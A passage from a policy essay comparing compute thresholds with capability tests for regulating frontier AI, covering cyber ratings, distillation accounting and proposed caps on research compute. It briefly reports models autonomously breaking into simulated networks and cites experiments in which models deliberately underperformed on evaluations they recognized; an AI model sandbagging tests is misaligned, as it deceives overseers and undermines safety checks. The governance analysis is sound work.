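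Outside review has already been useful. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The review showed readers that the evidence was weaker than the company's wording suggested, though it did not overturn the conclusion.

### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

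OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties the company's duties to what a model can do. In its April 2025 version, a model counted as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Models at the level below, "High", needed safeguards before release, while Critical models also needed them during development.

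OpenAI has rated two models Critical, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, has since published evidence that supports the rating. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of both models on a simulated company network, the hardest it has built. According to the abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists had reviewed the network's design and nobody had deliberately added a vulnerability. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

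Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model hacked a simulated network in all 12 of its runs. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computation. These results imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, but that figure doesn't apply to other networks. The simulation had no security team trying to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A rating that refers to many real, well-defended systems therefore still requires some extrapolation.

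The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not describe what an ordinary user can do. This is the right way to test for a capability trigger, because someone who steals the parameters may be able to remove the safeguards.

The choice of test also affects when a trigger applies. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A rule based on that network would have applied to Mythos Preview, but one based on Zero Energy would not have applied until the Astra models. The institute had built harder networks since April, yet the speed of progress still surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It now needs a harder test to tell the next models apart.

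### Capability definitions in law

The companies can rewrite these policies whenever they like, but a law could make the thresholds binding. In the Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 commentary *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues that Congress should start by directing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to define frontier models by the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk. CAISI, a federal body that evaluates models, would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly.

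Maldonado objects that the 10^26 threshold misses capable models that developers derive from larger ones. Besides distillation, developers can store a model's parameters less precisely or remove some of them, and keep much of the original's ability. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision. A capability definition would apply regardless of how a developer obtained the ability.

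The proposal leaves CAISI to choose the tests, the scores and the final judge, so most of the difficult decisions have yet to be made. CAISI would have to make them in consultation with companies that have an interest in the result. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that CAISI has no power to require reports of AI incidents. Since 2025, CAISI has concentrated on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks, which would help it write the first tests, but Congress would have to provide the enforcement powers.

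Maldonado also wants the definition to cover relatively few models, which conflicts with tying it to a dangerous ability. A law that covers any model that can break into a well-defended company network will cover a few models at first and many more as the ability becomes cheaper to reproduce. To keep the number small, CAISI would have to raise the threshold and exempt models that are no less dangerous than before. The European Union's comparison with the most advanced models has the same effect. Raising the threshold is reasonable if defences have improved, but not simply because the regulator has too many models to deal with.

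Mehta proposes combining capability triggers with a running measure of risk, based on the rules that make banks hold more capital when they take bigger risks. For models that companies use internally, a regulator would calculate

effective compute at risk = C × A × R

where C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy and R its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous or most widely deployed model so far. A model with C = 10^27, A = 0.5 and R = 0.2 scores 10^26. Higher scores would bring stricter isolation, more audits or slower deployment, and a model that crossed a threshold announced in advance on a test of dangerous abilities would face tighter controls immediately.

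The immediate trigger matters in this design because two of the terms are relative. If somebody builds a system twice as autonomous, the older model's A falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and its score halves, even though the model has not changed.

### A capability index as the yardstick

A law could instead use a statistical index that combines many benchmarks, such as the one that Ho and colleagues built. They estimate a model's expected score on a benchmark as

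score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The data fix only the differences between models and benchmarks, so the researchers had to choose a zero point and a unit. They set D = 0 and α = 1 for WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning.

On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and the strongest version of GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year. The formula shows why a single benchmark makes a poor legal threshold. It predicts 93.4% on WinoGrande for a model at 2.65 and 96.1% for a model a year ahead, at 3.20, and a few faulty questions could hide that difference. The index avoids this by giving more weight, in effect, to benchmarks on which the models' scores still differ.

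The researchers also related the index to the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time. The fitted relationship is

task length in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Legislators could debate a threshold of three hours more easily than one of 2.65.

An index would still be an awkward legal standard. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 of one another (equivalent to more than four months of progress), so a small change in the calculation could move several of them across a threshold. New benchmarks would also change the estimates for old models, so a law would have to specify which benchmarks count and who updates them.

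The larger problem is that the index measures overall capability, and a model could be unremarkable overall but still very good at hacking. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark, and worse on one involving images, than their overall capability predicted. The index therefore works as a filter, but a prohibition would need separate measures for hacking, weapons and automated research.

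### Why a capability is harder to measure than a yield

A capability test measures something closer to the harm than a FLOP count does, and better training methods do not make its result obsolete. In most other respects, testers have a harder job than the seismologists who measured nuclear explosions.

Triggers tied to what a model can do only work once the model is at least partly trained. Seismologists also measured nuclear tests after they happened, but a nuclear test destroys the device, whereas a dangerous AI model still exists after testing and can be copied.

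A test can also understate what a model can do. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will usually see it fail. Someone who tries 20 times and can recognize a success has an 88% chance of getting one. Better tools or instructions can make a similar difference, and users keep discovering them after a model's release. A failed test therefore shows only that the testers did not find the ability with the methods they used.

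The longest and hardest tasks are the most expensive to turn into tests. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automated research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

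Mehta cites experiments in which advanced models deliberately underperformed on evaluations they recognized. The closest nuclear equivalent is muffling an explosion by setting it off in an underground cavity, but the country conducting the test does the muffling itself. A model might underperform without its developer knowing, so even an honest company could report a false result.

Checking another country's models would be harder still. British seismologists estimated Soviet yields without Soviet permission, but the AI Security Institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to test its models with their safeguards off. A rival state would need similar access. It would also have to make sure that it had received the strongest model, and keep the test secret so that the developer could not train for it. Even then, the two governments would have no common scale for a model's results on a network break-in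 and a biology exam, whereas they can compare yields of 140 and 160 kilotons directly.

These difficulties are a bigger problem for a treaty than for a national law, because a government can order companies on its own territory to provide access and records. The government also needs people who can use that access and those records. Ziosi and co-authors argue that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models if it wants to verify what companies disclose under SB 53.

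### Earlier tests, forecasts and safety margins

Supporters of capability triggers can answer the objection about timing by proposing tests during training. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, called checkpoints. In a planned run of 10^27 FLOP, testers could examine the checkpoints at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP and stop the run if a triggering ability appeared. Anthropic's 2023 rule already required tests during a run if effective compute had risen enough.

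However, a checkpoint from pre-training has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so it may perform much worse than the finished model. Testers could give each checkpoint a short version of the later training, at extra cost. They would also need enough time to run the tests. Each run of Zero Energy takes a model at least five hours, and Anthropic lengthened its testing interval because hurried tests were less reliable.

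A developer could also forecast a model's abilities before training it. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years and predicted that by October 2028 the best models would complete tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper bound is almost 12 times the lower, and the forecast is for general ability, which is easier to predict than a specific dangerous one. A company's own forecasts should be better because it knows its methods and plans. A regulator could require the company to file forecasts before each large run and compare them with the later results. A company with a record of low forecasts would then have to accept a wider margin.

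The index can be used to estimate how wide a margin might be. Suppose a regulator thinks models become dangerous at 3.2 and tests them every six months. Progress of 0.55 a year adds about 0.28 between tests, and an allowance of 0.2 for measurement error brings the margin to 0.48. The trigger would then have to apply at about 2.7, which is close to GPT-5's level and almost a year of progress below the level the regulator considers dangerous. A trigger that early is acceptable if it requires more testing, but much harder to defend if it imposes a ban, because the ban would cover models that the regulator itself considers safe.

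Mehta would make the margin depend on how well outsiders had tested the model, with stricter controls for poorly tested models. A regulator would add up the hours experts spent attacking the model, weighted by the experts' independence and access. Hours with full access to the model's parameters would count in full, while hours with only an ordinary user's access would count for a fifth. Mehta describes these weightings as placeholders. The rule would at least give developers a reason to let testers in, which a simple pass mark does not.

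### Recalibrating a compute threshold

Evaluations could also keep a compute threshold up to date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using them to lower a training cap. A regulator could similarly adjust a filter by testing some models thoroughly and using the results to decide how much compute should trigger an examination of other models.

Suppose the regulator reviews the threshold every six months and finds that the least compute anyone has used to produce a dangerous ability is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. To allow for progress before the next review, the threshold should be about 1.2 × 10^25 if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 6 × 10^24 if it improves tenfold.

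The regulator would need each model's test results and training compute. Companies publish many test results but few compute figures, and outsiders' estimates of compute can be far off, as Sam McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models suggested. A law requiring companies to report their compute confidentially would fix this.

Even with regular reviews, a developer could use a new method to train a dangerous model below the threshold before the next review. Under a filter, the regulator could then lower the threshold and impose duties on that developer, but under a prohibition, it would learn that the cap was too high only after someone had built a model the cap was supposed to prevent.

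## Capability built from many runs, and caps on total research compute

A nuclear test has a definite time and place. The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty treats several explosions as one test, and adds their yields together, if they happen within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across. Training runs have no such natural boundary, because a developer may stop a run and resume it with different data, train one model on another's answers, or spread the work over several cities.

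The simplest case is a training run split across several sites. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from 2024, discusses proposals that would require data centres to check the identity of any customer who rents enough computing power to train a large model. A developer could avoid the check by dividing the run among three or four facilities and staying below the threshold at each. A threshold on the model's total training compute avoids this problem because the total is the same wherever the chips are, though a regulator needs records from every site to calculate it. Cases are harder when a model's abilities come from computation that may not belong in its total.

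### Getting capability without one large run

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) trains on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher) and learns skills that would have taken much more computation to learn from ordinary text. Nobody seems to have isolated how much computation this saves, because the studies of algorithmic progress that include distilled models differ in other ways from studies that exclude them.

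Developers can also start from an existing model's parameters. They may fine-tune the model, enlarge it, or convert it into a sparse model by copying parts of it into several "experts" and training further, a technique called sparse upcycling. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), adding about 1% to a model's compute can improve it as much as making the training run five to twenty times larger.

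Reinforcement learning has since raised the later stages' share of compute well above 1%, to roughly 20% for DeepSeek's R1. The counting rule determines how much of this work enters the total. Suppose a model with N parameters generates eight attempts at each task, and the developer trains only on the best one. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so each token the developer keeps requires 16N operations for generation across the eight attempts and 6N for training. A rule that counts only training leaves out 73% of the computation.

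The remaining route needs no further training. A finished model often does better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, and developers can improve it further by giving it tools and a memory. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that neither the European threshold nor Biden's revoked order counts this inference compute. He suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length.

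Extra inference takes a lot of compute for a company with millions of customers but little for someone with one important problem. A model with 30 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10^14 operations to produce an answer of 10,000 tokens. With a thousand times as much reasoning, an answer takes 6 × 10^17 operations, and about 1.7 million such answers use as much compute as one training run of 10^24 operations. An attacker who wants to break into one network may need only a handful of these answers.

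Governments could regulate the running of models directly. Ansari examined twenty ways to do so and found commercial technology in use for fifteen of them. But none was adequate against a capable state running its own models. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove its built-in safeguards.

### One student, four totals

A worked example shows how much the counting rule matters. All the inputs here are assumptions. A developer trains a teacher with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes

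6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This puts the teacher above the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The developer then trains a student with 30 billion parameters, also on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The teacher generated 5 trillion of those tokens, at 2 × (2 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^11 operations each, or 2 × 10^24 for the tokens kept. Because the developer threw away three tokens for every one it kept, generating them took 8 × 10^24 operations in total.

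| What counts toward the student's total | FLOP | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 3.6 × 10^24 | Below |
| Also the teacher's text that the developer kept | 5.6 × 10^24 | Below |
| Also the text it threw away | 1.16 × 10^25 | Above |
| Also the teacher's training | 3.56 × 10^25 | Above |

Counting the two training runs but not the writing gives 2.76 × 10^25, which is also above the threshold. The largest total is almost ten times the smallest, even though the student is the same model in every row.

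Ignoring the teacher's training compute and counting all of it both cause problems. If it never counts, a developer can train one large model, keep it private and release a series of capable students that all fall below the threshold. If it always counts in full, as in Aguirre's plan, even a toy model that learned from a few thousand of the teacher's answers starts with a count of 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A start-up that trains its model on the answers of another company's model also may not know how much compute went into that model.

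### How Europe and New York count

Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, a model's training compute includes compute used for activities meant to improve its capabilities before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The compute used to generate the teacher's text therefore counts toward the student's total. This probably includes discarded text, since producing it was part of the same activity, and in the example, whether it counts determines which side of the threshold the student falls on. The preamble does not mention the teacher's own training, and the natural reading is that this compute counts only toward the teacher's total.

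Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute, Heim and Koessler's figure, would use only 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The company would therefore not normally take on those duties, even if fine-tuning improved the model as much as a tenfold larger training run would have.

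The Commission set a high threshold because thousands of companies adapt existing models, most of them harmlessly, and the original developer already has duties for its own version. But the ratio measures the effort put into a modification and is a weak guide to its effect.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, with H100s running at half their peak speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Amendments in March 2026 replaced this rule with California's definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation. A distilled model now generally has to use more than 10^26 FLOP itself to be covered, about 22 times that amount.

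The old rule was a sensible compromise, because a model distilled from a frontier model deserves attention at a lower level of compute, and the $5 million minimum kept out toy models and most academic projects. Dropping the rule made New York's law consistent with California's, but it also removed the only provision in the American state laws aimed directly at this gap.

### Limiting the research budget

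A regulator could avoid arguments about which run belongs to which model by capping all the computation a company uses to make models more capable. Teacher models, student models, failed experiments and practice runs would then count toward the same cap. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty also capped a combined total, though only for charges fired together.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends starting with a hard cap on a company's total research compute. It argues that token taxes, data-centre moratoriums and six-month training pauses all have serious downsides. *How to pace the US frontier* considers a temporary halt to capability improvements, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running models.

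Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out the accounting in more detail. Their method has four steps:

1. The company logs everything its chips do, in chip-hours. Each entry records who started the job, on what hardware and when, along with the code and data for research jobs. If an AI agent launched the job, the entry points to that agent.
2. The company converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the work into capability research and everything else, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. It also estimates how much of its hardware sat idle.
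3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In their example of a company under no limit, 64% of compute goes to capability research and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% goes to customer conversations that the company later trains on, which brings the capability share to 66%. Safeguards against misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. Under a limit, the capability share falls to 20% and the share for serving customers rises to 51%. The company keeps its chips and can earn more from them, which makes the limit easier to accept than a ban on large training runs.

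Choosing the published projects at random, in proportion to their compute, is a good way to expose disguised capability research. If 10% of a company's "other" research is disguised capability research, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If 2% is disguised, the chance is only 45% for one report but over 99% across ten. This works only if readers can recognize capability research from a description the company wrote.

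Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method could verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about research done on computers outside the company's accounts and about capability work labelled as something else. Staff may do either without lying outright, by resolving every doubtful case in the company's favour. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even against determined opposition. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company limited to 20% might really use 26%, or 1.3 times its allowance.

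Their figure depends heavily on classifying compute by its purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but that nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise. Recognizing training is also much easier than identifying its purpose, because a training job's power use looks the same whether the job is meant to make a model more capable or to study why models deceive people.

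Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition of capability research. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole, but it makes some safety research compete with product development for the same 20%. A company in a race would be tempted to cut the safety work first. A guaranteed minimum for safety research would help, but officials would then have to decide what counts as safety research.

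### California's proposed cap

California is considering a limit of this kind. In November, the Governor released a review of the state's AI laws. It recommended giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. The state would not use this power until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," the review states, as quoted in AI Special Session's *Newsom*. That campaign page argues for an immediate cap because the danger may become clear too late.

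On 7 December, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. The same day, lawmakers introduced a legislative package that would establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports the main terms of Becker's bill:

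- Leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much compute goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify them.
- The state would cap the share of compute that a company devotes to recursive self-improvement.
- Companies would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.
- The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

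Becker said the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest, but did not name them. The emergency office could also require that a minimum share go to reducing risks, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Before taking any such step, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. The legislature has not yet debated the bill.

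The two accounts differ on what the cap covers. Focal News describes a limit on AI systems that improve themselves, while Data Governance Signal describes a limit on compute used to build more capable systems. The second is much broader, since it includes experiments that people design and run. The narrower version would be easy to avoid if the law adopted the governor's phrase "without human input", because a company could have an employee approve each experiment that a model proposed. A log like Dean and Larsen's would at least show how many of those experiments an agent had started.

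### Whether a share erodes

A limit on research compute closes most of the gaps in a single-run threshold, at least inside the companies it covers. But it still counts an input. Let the amount of research a company can do be

R = s × K × E

where s is the share of compute it may spend on capability research, K is its total compute and E is the efficiency of its methods, set to 1 when the cap begins. Cutting s from 66% to 20% reduces R by a factor of 3.3. Growth in K and E then restores it:

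| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to recover if the company adds no chips | Time to recover if its compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 4 months |

If a cap limits research to a share of a company's chips rather than a fixed number, the company can expand its research by adding chips, as the right-hand column shows. A company with a million chips that must cut its research to 200,000 of them can get back to 660,000 by expanding to 3.3 million chips, most of which serve paying customers. The hard cap in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* would prevent this, though better methods would weaken that cap too.

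A share cap has not failed when the company's research returns to its original level, because an unrestricted company with the same chips and methods would by then be doing 3.3 times as much. The capped company stays at that disadvantage for as long as the cap is in force. A share cap limits the speed of research, so it does not fail at a single point as a prohibition cap does.

The cap should also slow the growth of E, since a company that runs fewer experiments finds fewer improvements. The table includes a yearly gain of 1.5 for this reason. The formula may also overstate the erosion because researchers tend to need larger experiments as models advance. But some discoveries need very little compute. For example, 200,000 H100s could repeat the experiments in the original transformer paper in about half a second. And if AI models come to do most of the research, a better model makes each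 permitted chip-hour more productive. The waiting period in Becker's bill addresses that problem more directly than the cap does.

The emergency office could offset the erosion by lowering the share each quarter. If efficiency tripled in a year, holding R steady would require cutting a 20% share to 6.7% if the company added no chips, or to 1.7% if its compute grew fourfold. Unlike lowering a treaty's cap on training runs, this would not require a search for smaller clusters, because the auditors would already be looking at all of the company's chips. But an error of six percentage points would be nearly as large as the 6.7% allowance and more than three times the 1.7% one. Long before the share reached zero, the amount of research a company could do would depend mainly on how it labelled its work.

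Better methods would also help companies outside the cap. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of falling training costs: more developers can reach a given level of performance, and each developer can reach a higher level. Lowering the share addresses the second effect at the five companies in Becker's bill, but it doesn't stop more developers from reaching a given level. A sixth company could also train its own model on the answers those five sell to customers.
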